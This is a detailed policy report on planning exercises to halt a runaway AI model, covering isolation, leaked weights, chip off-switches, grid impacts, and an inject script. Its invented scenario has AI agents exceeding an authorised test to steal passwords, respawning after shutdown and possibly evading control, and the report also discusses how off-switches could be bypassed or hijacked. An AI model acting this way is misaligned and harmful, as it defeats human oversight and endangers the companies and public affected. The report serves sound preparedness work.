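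Alder could prepare for this by requiring customers in its licences to register each server and stop on request. It could also design the software to need new permission from Alder every few hours. If Alder withheld permission, honest customers' copies would stop automatically, but somebody who had stolen the weights could probably remove the check.

When the cloud company has found a machine, it should normally isolate the machine before switching it off. Switching it off immediately would erase its memory and, on some rented servers, its temporary disks. Isolation means changing the network settings so that the machine can communicate only with the investigators. The model may still be running, but it can no longer receive requests or use tools. Planners have to decide whether an isolated copy of the model counts as stopped, because the cloud company will probably report that it does.

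Isolation can still do harm, since the same machine may run the customer's payroll or website. As Ansari points out, suspending an account does not affect machines the customer owns, and the customer may move to a provider in another country. The two cloud companies should therefore act at about the same time and tell each other which customers to watch for.

### Copies that escape both

Someone could have stolen the weights behind the last 100 copies in the Alder case, or a customer could have passed them on. Either way, the copies can run without Alder's gateway, keys or permission, and without an internet connection. If Alder had published the weights, there could be many thousands of such copies, most of them held by people who had done nothing wrong.

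Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, conclude that it is very hard to stop people from using a powerful model once its weights are public or in malicious hands. They would prefer to stop the weights from spreading. They suggest, among other measures, designing models that run only on particular hardware, but they rate this as not yet having even a working prototype. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that releasing a single sufficiently capable open model could make an off-switch for AI impossible worldwide.

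To help investigators find copies, Alder could calculate a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, and ask companies to search their storage for it. This would find only exact copies, because even a small change to the file produces a different hash. Websites that distribute models could remove the file, which would prevent new downloads but not affect copies already downloaded. In his survey, Perez found no law that requires these sites to stop. The agents' activity may be the best clue, since a copy that attacks other companies leaves traces on their systems.

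In a first exercise, the players should have a fair chance of finding some of these copies. A controller could reveal that 60 are at a university that downloaded them under an old research agreement and will stop them if asked. The other 40 could remain missing, so officials have to decide what to do about them.

### What a chipmaker can do now

There is no public evidence that any major AI chipmaker can turn off chips it has already sold, although an official who has heard of AI kill switches may call and ask for this. The chipmaker would mainly contribute information and expert help.

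Sales records show who bought the chips, but not necessarily who has them now. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Support engineers can advise a data centre on shutting down a large group of chips without damaging them. Chipmakers also issue software updates, but the owner usually decides when to install them, and updates can't reach offline machines.

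Some data on chip locations also exists. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It is a service for customers who sign up, so it is unlikely to cover a thief running Alder's model on a private machine.

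A more reliable location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Repeating the check with several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

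Experts differ on how soon chips' locations could be tracked. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest grade for readiness. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term and reserves the more pessimistic rating for tamper-resistant hardware. That distinction seems right, given what Nvidia has announced since. But even a perfect location check can't identify the model running on a chip. If officials learned that a group of unregistered chips was in a certain city, they would still need somebody to go there and see what the chips were doing.

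### Chip-location legislation

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind for some chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would have to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad, within a year of enactment. An earlier text, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), includes options such as periodic audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks through a trusted server. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a periodic audit. Unannounced visits would help with this.

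The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has publicly opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. It also argues that rushing unproven security features into law could damage foreign trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

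The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to include. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text was still not public on 4 December, so planners should check whether it includes the location requirement.

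Even if it is, it would contribute little to a halt. The committee's version covers only chips abroad, so it would not apply to copies of Alder's model in American data centres. It is meant to detect chips diverted to forbidden destinations, and a chip that fails the check would keep working.

### Off-switches inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless somebody keeps giving it permission. Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*, and each block would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. The process has five steps:

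1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its part of the work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues permissions, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
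5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts of the chip next to them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

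To order a halt, the authority would stop issuing licences, but chips would keep running until they used up their existing allowance. If a licence lasts a busy chip one day and renewals are spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 12 hours and all within 24. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, to give people time to restore communications after a network failure. With three-day licences, only a sixth of the chips would stop in the first 12 hours. Shorter licences would make a halt faster, but an ordinary network failure would then be more likely to stop chips by accident.

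The design would work well alongside a power cut. A chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chips could not resume work after the electricity came back until the authority issued new licences.

However, the switch could not stop only Alder's model. The blocks count operations regardless of which program they belong to, so withholding licences would stop everything on the chip. Ansari describes a gentler proposal from RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would make a large model almost useless, but it would slow everything else on the chip just as much.

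The authority's signing keys would also become a very attractive target. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to act together to use the keys. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that a misaligned AI could break into an off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems.

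Nvidia has stated a similar objection. In an August 2025 company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that customers would lose trust in American technology. He did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and control. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but its security argument is serious. Petrie's thousands of blocks make the switch harder to bypass but do much less to protect the people and computers that hold the keys.

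Off-switches embedded in chips will not be available for the next round of exercises. Ansari says they still need research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such features. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, which means between 2032 and 2034 if the work began now. Planners should give the chipmaker in their script only the powers that real chipmakers have, so that players who count on an off-switch discover during the exercise that it does not exist.

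### Cutting the power

A data centre's operator can stop every chip in a building by cutting the power, whatever the software is doing. A utility may not be able to do so alone, because the building's batteries and generators take over when the grid supply fails and could keep the servers running for hours.

Before cutting power, the operator needs to know which hall contains the machines, which circuits feed it, and who else has equipment there. It should also ask whether investigators have copied the logs. Perez warns that a power cut may corrupt or destroy the records needed to reconstruct what happened. If there is time, the operator should shut down the servers normally before disconnecting them. It also has to warn the utility.

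### Role cards

The companies depend on each other for information, but Perez found no law that requires firms sharing an AI deployment to cooperate in a halt. The EU AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but those agreements don't cover cooperation in a halt. Perez recommends that everyone whose help a halt would require agree to a binding plan before deployment.

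Voluntary cooperation can help. After the Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left. An AI halt would strain such a group more if it reduced members' revenue.

Planners can give each company's players a *role card*, a page describing who they are, what they know and what they have to do. The table lists suggested contents for five cards in the Alder case.

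| Company | People to send | Tasks | Questions for its lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A manager who may close the service; the duty engineer; a security analyst; a lawyer | Verify the order; preserve the logs; close the service and clear queued tasks; list the customers that hold the weights | Does the order cover copies abroad? May Alder share its customer list? |
| Each cloud company | The head of the night shift; an abuse investigator; a customer manager; a lawyer | Match Alder's list to accounts; isolate the machines and save evidence; warn customers; report what it could not identify | May staff inspect a customer's machine? Who pays if they stop the wrong one? |
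| A customer with agents | The manager responsible for the agents; a system administrator; a lawyer on call | List the agents' tools; revoke their credentials; stop the program from restarting; record unfinished work | Does a request from Alder bind the customer? May it hand over personal data? |
| The chipmaker | A product security engineer; a support engineer; somebody with access to sales records; a lawyer | Find likely buyers; say how old its location data is; advise on safe shutdown; explain what it cannot do remotely | May it reveal buyers' names? Could it be liable for a disabling update? |
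| The data-centre operator | The shift manager; an electrical engineer; a lawyer on call | Identify the hall and its circuits; shut down servers in order; keep backup power off; coordinate with the utility | Does the order override contracts with other tenants? |

Each card should also limit what the player can do. Planners might write on the duty engineer's card that the engineer is able to shut down Alder's service but needs approval from a vice-president, who is on a flight until noon. They could give the cloud company's investigator a customer list with two names misspelled. Small obstacles like these are more realistic than a dramatic refusal, and they test whether a company has a deputy who can give approval or a second way to check names.

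Lawyers will probably hesitate longest over whether the government is requesting the halt or ordering it. If Alder stops voluntarily, its customers may claim that it broke their contracts. An order gives it a much better defence. Alder's lawyer might therefore ask for an order even when its chief executive is willing to stop, which is another reason for the government to have one ready.

Restrictions on sharing customer data are another likely cause of delay. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers. A provider may disclose data if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. That exception might cover agents inside a hospital's network but not agents that are stealing passwords. The cloud company can usually isolate a machine without disclosing what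 is on it, so its lawyer should consider isolation and disclosure separately.

In Europe, lawyers may dispute which company has to act. Perez explains that a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can take over the original provider's legal duties. Planners could make one of Alder's 25 customers such a firm. The customer would then be responsible for a system that Alder might be better able to stop.

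### Why companies may decline to play

The people on these cards are busy, and their employers have good reasons to keep them out of the exercise. A developer may fear that it will reveal trade secrets, such as how many copies of a model the company runs, where they are and which customers use them. Using the invented company, Alder, reduces this risk because real engineers can apply their knowledge of such services to Alder's numbers without describing their own systems. If planners want real shutdown times, they can ask for broad ranges, such as "under 15 minutes" or "over an hour". In the United States, companies can also ask whether CISA's programme for protecting critical infrastructure information would shield their submissions from public-records requests.

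Liability is harder to deal with. Suppose an exercise shows that a developer needs nine hours to close a service, and a real accident follows a year later. Lawyers for the victims would want the after-action report, since it would show that the company knew about the problem. Evaluators can reduce this risk by recording results for Alder and leaving each company to write its own private list of improvements. The host agency can promise in writing not to use what it sees for enforcement, but it should make clear that a court could still demand the records. A company's lawyers may still prefer not to find out about such problems, but turning down a chance to practise might also look bad in court.

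Companies worry about competition law because the exercise brings rivals together to discuss when they would stop selling their products. An agreement among developers to withdraw similar models could look like a cartel. The government should therefore call the meeting, set a written agenda and have a competition lawyer present. Players should discuss technical facts but not prices, sales or release plans, and each company should decide for itself what to do with its own service. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. That is a helpful precedent, but jointly deciding to halt products goes well beyond sharing information, so planners should ask the authorities for advice on the script.

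Companies may also worry about news reports that they have rehearsed losing control of their AI. The host can leave companies off the public list if they ask, as two did at the Army's exercise in April. It can also announce all the participants together, so that no company appears to have a special problem. Some may come to see taking part as good publicity, particularly if they sell to hospitals or power companies that want to know what happens in an emergency.

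If a company still refuses, planners can use stand-ins, ideally former engineers from AI and cloud companies, who know which steps are slow and which excuses are plausible. Before play, planners give them a sheet listing how long each action takes and how likely it is to fail. For example, closing the gateway might take 10 minutes and fail one time in 20, while matching customer names might take two hours and fail one time in four. The controller rolls dice for each attempt, so players can't assume every instruction will work.

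These numbers will be guesses unless companies help supply them. A developer that won't attend might still answer a one-page questionnaire, perhaps through an industry body that removes its name. The developer could state who can authorise a shutdown at night, how long the shutdown takes and whether staff have ever tried one. If the answers vary widely, planners should run the halt once with the fastest times and once with the slowest. They should also keep a place open for the real company, because it may decide to send an engineer next time if its staff see a stand-in play its part badly.

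## What the halt would do to the power grid and to services that use AI

A halt would affect many people who have never dealt with Alder. If officials switch off whole data centres, grid operators suddenly have more electricity than anyone is using. If officials stop only the model, the hospitals, banks and security teams that rely on it have to manage without it. In an exercise, the players who agreed on the halt would then have to deal with a second crisis caused by it.

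### How large a halt the grid would notice

Closing Alder's service would make almost no difference to the grid. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at most. If each of the 1,000 copies in the invented case ran on one such server, they would use about 10 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. All 10,000 suitable servers at the two cloud companies would use about 100 MW. On a July morning in 2026, PJM was supplying about 100,000 MW.

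A GridEx storyline therefore needs a much broader order. Suppose the two cloud companies cannot tell which servers run Alder's model, and officials propose switching off entire data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Data centres there draw up to about 4,250 MW, according to figures from the local utility, Dominion Energy, in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Removing 3,000 MW would mean shutting down about 70% of that load. Dominion also says that Loudoun and a neighbouring cluster handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. Even if this is a large exaggeration, the order would stop many services besides AI, and the executives at the tabletop might well refuse to support it.

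### When data centres left the grid

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. NERC's *Incident Review* traces the loss to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 pm. Automatic switches tried three times from each end to reconnect the line, but the fault was permanent, so the attempts resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protective equipment cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

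Data centres have batteries to carry them through such voltage dips. Some also have a control that counts the dips and, typically after three in a minute, moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours, although the utilities had not disconnected any of it.

The surplus raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz (cycles per second), and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to as much as 7% above normal, so operators disconnected capacitors, devices that raise voltage. NERC did not consider either change dangerous, but it warned that the risk would grow as data centres grew.

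The next record loss in the same region was more than twice as large. On 22 July 2026, after a power line failed in northern Virginia, about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. PJM reports that 2,970 MW switched first and that the resulting high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to follow. These figures are preliminary, and the two stages total 4,069 MW rather than 3,800 MW. Grid frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

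In both cases the computers kept running on batteries and generators, so a drop in demand on the grid is poor evidence that a model has stopped. Planners can test whether the players know this. In one possible scene, a utility tells the minister that demand at one of the data centres has dropped to zero, and an aide drafts a statement that the halt has succeeded. Twenty minutes later, a fuel company phones the emergency centre to request a police escort for tankers taking diesel to that data centre's generators.

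The second wave in 2026 suggests another inject, in which a data centre that received no order also disconnects from the grid while the cloud companies are shutting down. Some players will probably suspect that Alder's agents are attacking the power system. If asked, the control-room staff should be able to explain that high voltage may be the cause.

NERC has been working on the problem since August 2024, when it set up a task force, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). Its board noted in the *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) that planning studies had failed to predict numerous losses of this kind since 2022. NERC sent the industry recommendations in September 2025 and a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), on 4 May 2026. Grid companies had until 3 August to answer 33 questions about seven actions, which include finding out how quickly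 a data centre's demand can change and what makes the centre disconnect, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

In July, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for these customers by 31 December. PJM expects rules in 2027, the year of GridEx IX, on how much disturbance a data centre must tolerate, so many participants will already be thinking about the subject. In August 2026, no NERC standard yet applied to data centres themselves. Planners should not assume that a data centre has to warn the control room before it shuts down, although its contract with the utility may require this.

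### Three thousand megawatts at once

A grid's *frequency response* is the sudden loss, in megawatts, that moves its frequency by 0.1 hertz. For the Eastern Interconnection, the median in 2024 was 2,321 MW once the generators had adjusted, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). A rough estimate of the change is:

frequency change = (lost demand ÷ frequency response) × 0.1 hertz

If the grid's frequency response is 2,321 MW per 0.1 hertz, losing 3,000 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.13 hertz (3,000 ÷ 2,321 × 0.1), from 60 to about 60.13 hertz. The estimated rise depends on which frequency response figure planners use.

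| Frequency response used | MW per 0.1 hertz | Frequency after losing 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the July 2024 event | about 3,190 | 60.09 |
| Median in 2024, after generators adjusted | 2,321 | 60.13 |
| Median in 2024, in the first seconds | 1,980 | 60.15 |
| Weakest event in 2024, after generators adjusted | 1,227 | 60.24 |
| Minimum the grid had to provide in 2025 | 922.9 | 60.33 |

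The minimum, from NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025), is a reasonable worst case. The median looks pessimistic compared with the two real events. Using the median, the predicted rise would have been 0.065 hertz in 2024, when the actual rise was 0.047 hertz. For the first wave alone in 2026, it would have been 0.13 hertz, when the actual peak was 0.092 hertz.

One likely reason is that NERC designed the measure for the loss of a power station, when other stations have to produce more. After a loss of demand, stations have to produce less, which is often easier unless they are already running at their minimum. Planners who want a harder problem could set the shutdown at 4 am in spring, when demand is low and many stations have little room to cut back.

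If the data centres instead reduce their demand by 100 MW a minute for 30 minutes, and power stations match each cut a minute later, the surplus never exceeds about 100 MW and frequency rises by only 0.004 hertz. With a five-minute delay, the rise is about 0.02 hertz. If nobody turns the power stations down, frequency still ends up at about 60.13 hertz, so the slower reduction helps only if the control room knows about it and acts.

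The formula also treats the whole interconnection as a single unit, which is roughly right for frequency but not for voltage. When demand falls suddenly, voltage rises most near the lost demand, as it did in Virginia. The surplus power also flows into neighbouring systems. In the July 2026 event, PJM's exports to its neighbours rose by about 3,200 MW in 30 seconds, an increase that could overload a line already near its limit. The formula cannot show either effect, so a GridEx planner should ask PJM or another operator to run the case on its simulator.

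The drawback of a gradual shutdown is that the suspect model may keep running. The average server runs for an extra 15 minutes if the reduction is spread evenly over 30 minutes, and an extra five if it is spread over ten. PJM's quick recovery in July suggests that a ten-minute reduction might be manageable.

It would be better to stop the model first and reduce the power afterwards. But idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so stopping all the software at once would itself cause a large drop in demand. Some developers have had chips perform useless calculations to smooth out power use during training. Data centres could do the same here, replacing Alder's model with harmless work and then gradually reducing that work.

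Control rooms can also build on an existing procedure. On 2 July 2026, PJM warned large customers in three areas that it might ask them to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, but it never needed to ask, according to ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. The procedure moves data centres off the grid without stopping their computers, so it would not carry out a halt. But it gives operators a list of people to call and wording that both sides recognise.

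In the main grid inject, a data-centre operator phones PJM's control room at 2 pm. The government has ordered the operator and its neighbours to shed 3,000 MW within ten minutes, but the operator can take 30 minutes if PJM asks. The control room has to choose how fast the load should drop, and someone in government has to decide whether to accept the delay.

### Bringing the data centres back

Data centres that all reconnect at once would cause the opposite problem. NERC's 2024 review recommends that agreements with large customers specify how fast they may return. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that data centres should restart in a planned sequence. Savalia notes that some backup systems switch back to the grid automatically as soon as voltage recovers, while others need someone to transfer them by hand. Neighbouring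 data centres may therefore reconnect hours apart, regardless of when they are told to restart.

At 5:30 pm in the exercise, the government approves a restart, and three data centres tell the utility that they will be back at full power in ten minutes. Demand is already near its peak because households are cooking dinner, so the utility will let the three add only 100 MW a minute between them. The data centres then have to agree who goes first, and the one that hosts a hospital's records has a better claim than the one that makes the most money.

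### When the model stops answering

The June withdrawal of Anthropic's two models is weak evidence about how much customers depend on AI, because few can have built much around those models in three days and the company's other models were still available. A hospital that had used Alder's model for a year would find it much harder to switch.

How much a service suffers depends mostly on how quickly it can change to another model and how long its staff can work without one. Figures on how many organisations use AI don't measure either. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gives a better indication. It found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI, but the firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly important. Three companies accounted for 44% of the outside model suppliers the firms named, so one halt could affect many banks at the same time. The survey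 is two years old, and dependence has probably increased since.

Many important AI tools would keep working if Alder's model were halted. Hospitals use specialised systems to flag suspicious scans, and banks generally detect card fraud with their own models. Alder's general-purpose model is more likely to be used to write notes, answer customers and change software. The following examples are invented.

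| Service | What stops | What staff can do instead | Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintenance | Agents that write, test and install fixes | Finish urgent fixes by hand or reverse them | A water company's agents stop after installing a security fix on 400 of 1,000 machines, and the two versions don't work together |
| Hospitals | Drafting of notes and discharge letters | Type them | A hospital says discharges now take twice as long and its emergency department will be full by 6 pm |
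| Banks | Customer assistants and help for fraud investigators | Move staff to the phones; delay risky payments | A bank asks its regulator for permission to hold all large transfers until the next day |
| Call centres | Automated agents that answer calls | Play a recorded message; give urgent calls priority | A gas company's line receives 1,000 calls an hour and its staff can answer 300; some callers are reporting leaks |
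| Government offices | Translation, and the sorting of applications | Postpone routine cases | A benefits office will miss the overnight payment run unless 40 people check files until midnight |

The gas company's queue grows by 700 people an hour, so restoring the model after three hours leaves up to 2,100 people waiting. Players should expect the disruption to outlast the halt. They should also ask where Alder's customers have gone for a replacement. If most of them turn to one competitor within the hour, that company may have to ration its service, and it has no obvious way to know which customers are hospitals.

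### What real outages show

Earlier failures offer some guidance on how disruption spreads. On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded OpenAI's systems and took ChatGPT down for about four hours, partly because the fault also locked engineers out of the controls they needed to fix it. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's website, and full recovery took about 15 hours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but some organisations spent days repairing machines by hand.

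All of these were accidents, and customers knew the supplier was trying to restore service as fast as it could. After a halt, there may be nobody who can tell them when the model will return, or whether it will. They would then find it harder to decide whether to wait or pay for a replacement. An inject could have a hospital director ask the government for a return date when the government doesn't have one.

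The Associated Press reported that within one week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. None of these outages involved an AI model being unavailable, so they are not direct evidence of how organisations would cope without one.

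They are more useful for suggesting how an unrelated banking failure in the same week as a halt could easily be mistaken for one of its effects, or for an attack by the agents. The November cases also have an indirect link to AI. Organisations have been hurrying to fix software flaws that AI discovered, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such work. A halt that interrupts repairs halfway could make such outages worse. Planners could add one failure unrelated to Alder and see how long the players take to rule out the halt as its cause.

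### Whether to exempt defenders

Security teams are likely to lose their AI tools when they need them most. A halt would stop any tools that run on Alder's model, and officials may extend it to related models that share the fault. Meanwhile, some of Alder's copies are still running, and ordinary criminals have noticed that their targets are short of help. A team that lost the kind of AI tool Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in might spend the whole first day of the crisis reading logs.

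This is a serious argument for letting defenders keep the model. The June precedent of restoring Mythos 5 to trusted users first adds little support, because in the Alder case officials would worry about the model itself. Security tools often have access to logs, passwords and the controls that isolate other machines, so they are about the worst place to leave a model that may be evading control.

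Exemptions also make it harder to find the missing copies. If every authorised copy has stopped, any sign of Alder's model on a network means a copy has escaped. If 50 copies have permission to run, investigators have to check each sighting against a list. The list will probably grow, because hospitals and power companies can also make a good case for exemption.

Under the earlier halt rule, whether to stop the defenders' copies depends on how much damage those copies could cause. Suppose stopping them would allow attacks that cost $0.5 billion. If the copies could cause only 1% of a $100 billion loss, stopping them is worthwhile when the probability of lost control is above 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 100), or 50%. If they hold administrator passwords and could cause 10% of the loss, the threshold falls to 5%. At a probability of 5.7%, officials should exempt the first group and stop the second. They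 should therefore ask each team first what its copy can reach, and then how important the team is.

It would usually be safer to stop the suspect model everywhere and give defenders a substitute from another developer. An open-weight model on their own servers would be best, because it would keep working if the authorities closed several commercial services. Defenders would have to install and test it beforehand. If officials grant an exemption, they could limit it to a copy that reads logs on an isolated machine, has no tools, and loses its permission after 12 hours. The copy could still give misleading answers, so a person should check anything important.

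For this inject, the head of security at a power company calls the national cyber agency 15 minutes after the halt. Alder's model was tracing an intruder when the halt began, and the security team wants it back for six hours. The agency should first ask about passwords. If nobody does, a controller can reveal an hour later that the copy of the model had permission to change the company's firewall.

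### Running in isolation

Infrastructure companies can draw on CI Fortify, an initiative CISA launched on 5 May 2026 to help essential services keep going during a conflict. Its first part, isolation, means deliberately disconnecting from outside companies and operating without reliable telecommunications, internet access, suppliers or service providers, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Operators should be able to run this way for weeks or months, at a reduced level of service, according to Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks*. The second part, recovery, includes keeping backups, documenting systems, and practising how to replace them or work by hand.

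An AI developer such as Alder is an outside supplier, so a company that can manage without any of its outside suppliers can manage without Alder. In most respects a halt would be easier to handle than the emergency CI Fortify prepares for, because telephones and the internet would still work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the initiative also asks operators to discuss their communications dependencies with their vendors. Operators could also ask these vendors which products send data to an AI model, because a utility that has no contract with Alder may still depend on it through a maintenance program bought from another company.

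CI Fortify concentrates on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia's cyber agency, the FBI and other partners on isolating these systems and the ones that support them. The guidance would help a water company keep its pumps running after a halt, but would probably do little for a call centre or a benefits office. Hospitals fall somewhere in between. The American Hospital Association welcomed the initiative as timely for hospitals (*CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks*, 2026). However, a hospital's most immediate loss might be the software that writes its letters.

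The guidance is also voluntary, but in *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects investigators and insurers to hold companies to it after an incident. Some players will therefore have tested plans and others untested ones, and an exercise is a fairly cheap way to tell them apart.

Isolating a utility can also conflict with the rest of the response. It protects the utility from agents that have not yet reached its control systems, but cuts off any cloud-based AI security tool, even one the halt does not cover. An isolated control room might also miss an emailed schedule for shutting down 3,000 MW of data centres. The utility needs a telephone line or radio link that stays open, and the data centres need the contact details for it.

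A host exercise lasts only two or three days, but planners can cover weeks of isolation by skipping ahead. On the second morning, a controller announces that it is now day 12, Alder's model is still off, and the water company has been running its pumps by hand. Four of its nine trained operators are ill or exhausted, and the supplier of its maintenance software offers to reconnect it through another AI model that nobody at the company has tested. The players have until noon to accept the offer, borrow operators from a neighbouring company, or ask the government to bring Alder back.

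## A worked script for the halt, from first report to restart

The script for the invented Alder case follows GridEx's format, with two days of distributed play and an executive tabletop on the third. Utilities are the first to notice the break-ins, which could have many causes, and nobody has reason to suspect an AI model until later in the morning.

The planners know the ground truth from the start. During the night, Alder's agents went beyond an authorised test and began collecting other companies' passwords. Of the 1,000 running copies, 700 are on Alder's own service, 120 at cloud company A and 80 at cloud company B. A university runs another 60, and none of the players knows where the last 40 are.

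### The events list

Core injects are the same everywhere, but local planners may rewrite or drop local injects. The second day of play is day 12 of the scenario, and the tabletop has its own clock.

| No. | Time | From | To | Message | Expected action | Decision it forces | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 09:00 | Security contractor | Each utility's security desk | Somebody used a supplier's password to read 300 files in two minutes; a list of account names follows | Lock the account; send the list to E-ISAC | Report now or investigate first? | Core |
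| 2 | 10:20 | Cloud company A | National cyber agency | A customer's AI system has opened 40 accounts nobody asked for, and its bill has risen twentyfold | Call the customer and Alder | Is this connected to the break-ins? | Core |
| 3 | 10:40 | Allied intelligence service | National intelligence service | Alder's engineers fear they have lost control of their model | Ask what the source actually saw | How much should this report count? | Core |
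| 4 | 10:50 | National security adviser's office | Cyber agency's duty officer | An incident form with the severity box empty, due in 15 minutes | Fill it in and say what is unconfirmed | Is this an AI emergency? | Core |
| 5 | 11:10 | Alder's log search | Alder's security analyst | Agents in an authorised test used six outside accounts; two are also on the utilities' lists | Save the logs; send the names to the cyber agency | Tell the government now or finish investigating? | Core |
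| 6 | 11:40 | Caller posing as the cyber agency | Alder's duty engineer | Shut the service down within five minutes | Call the agency back on the agreed number | Is the order genuine? | Core |
| 7 | 12:00 | Alder's chief executive and lawyer | Three government agencies | Alder will stop tomorrow, after warning hospitals, and wants one official to negotiate with | Name the official; set a deadline | Who leads, and is the delay acceptable? | Core |
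| 8 | 12:40 | Government lawyer | Deputy minister | A draft order to "shut down the Alder model" | Specify which copies and for how long; sign it or refuse in writing | Order a halt? | Core |
| 9 | 13:00 | Alder's control screen | Alder's duty engineer | 700 copies have stopped and 700 new ones have started | Set the required number to zero; correct the first report | Who tells the deputy minister? | Core |
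| 10 | 13:15 | A power company's head of security | Cyber agency | The company needs the model for six more hours to trace an intruder | Ask which passwords its copy holds | Exempt defenders? | Local |
| 11 | 13:30 | Cloud company B | Deputy minister | Company A has isolated its 120 copies; B must switch off a whole data hall to stop its 80, and needs confirmation by phone within 20 minutes | Ask who else uses the hall | How wide should the halt be? | Core |
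| 12 | 14:00 | Data-centre operator | Grid control room | The government may order 3,000 MW of demand off the grid; the operator could take 10 or 30 minutes | Choose a speed; list the power stations to turn down | How fast can demand fall? | Local |
| 13 | 14:45 | Reporter | Press officers | The reporter has the draft order and will publish in 20 minutes | Issue a statement of at most 60 words | What should the public hear? | Core |
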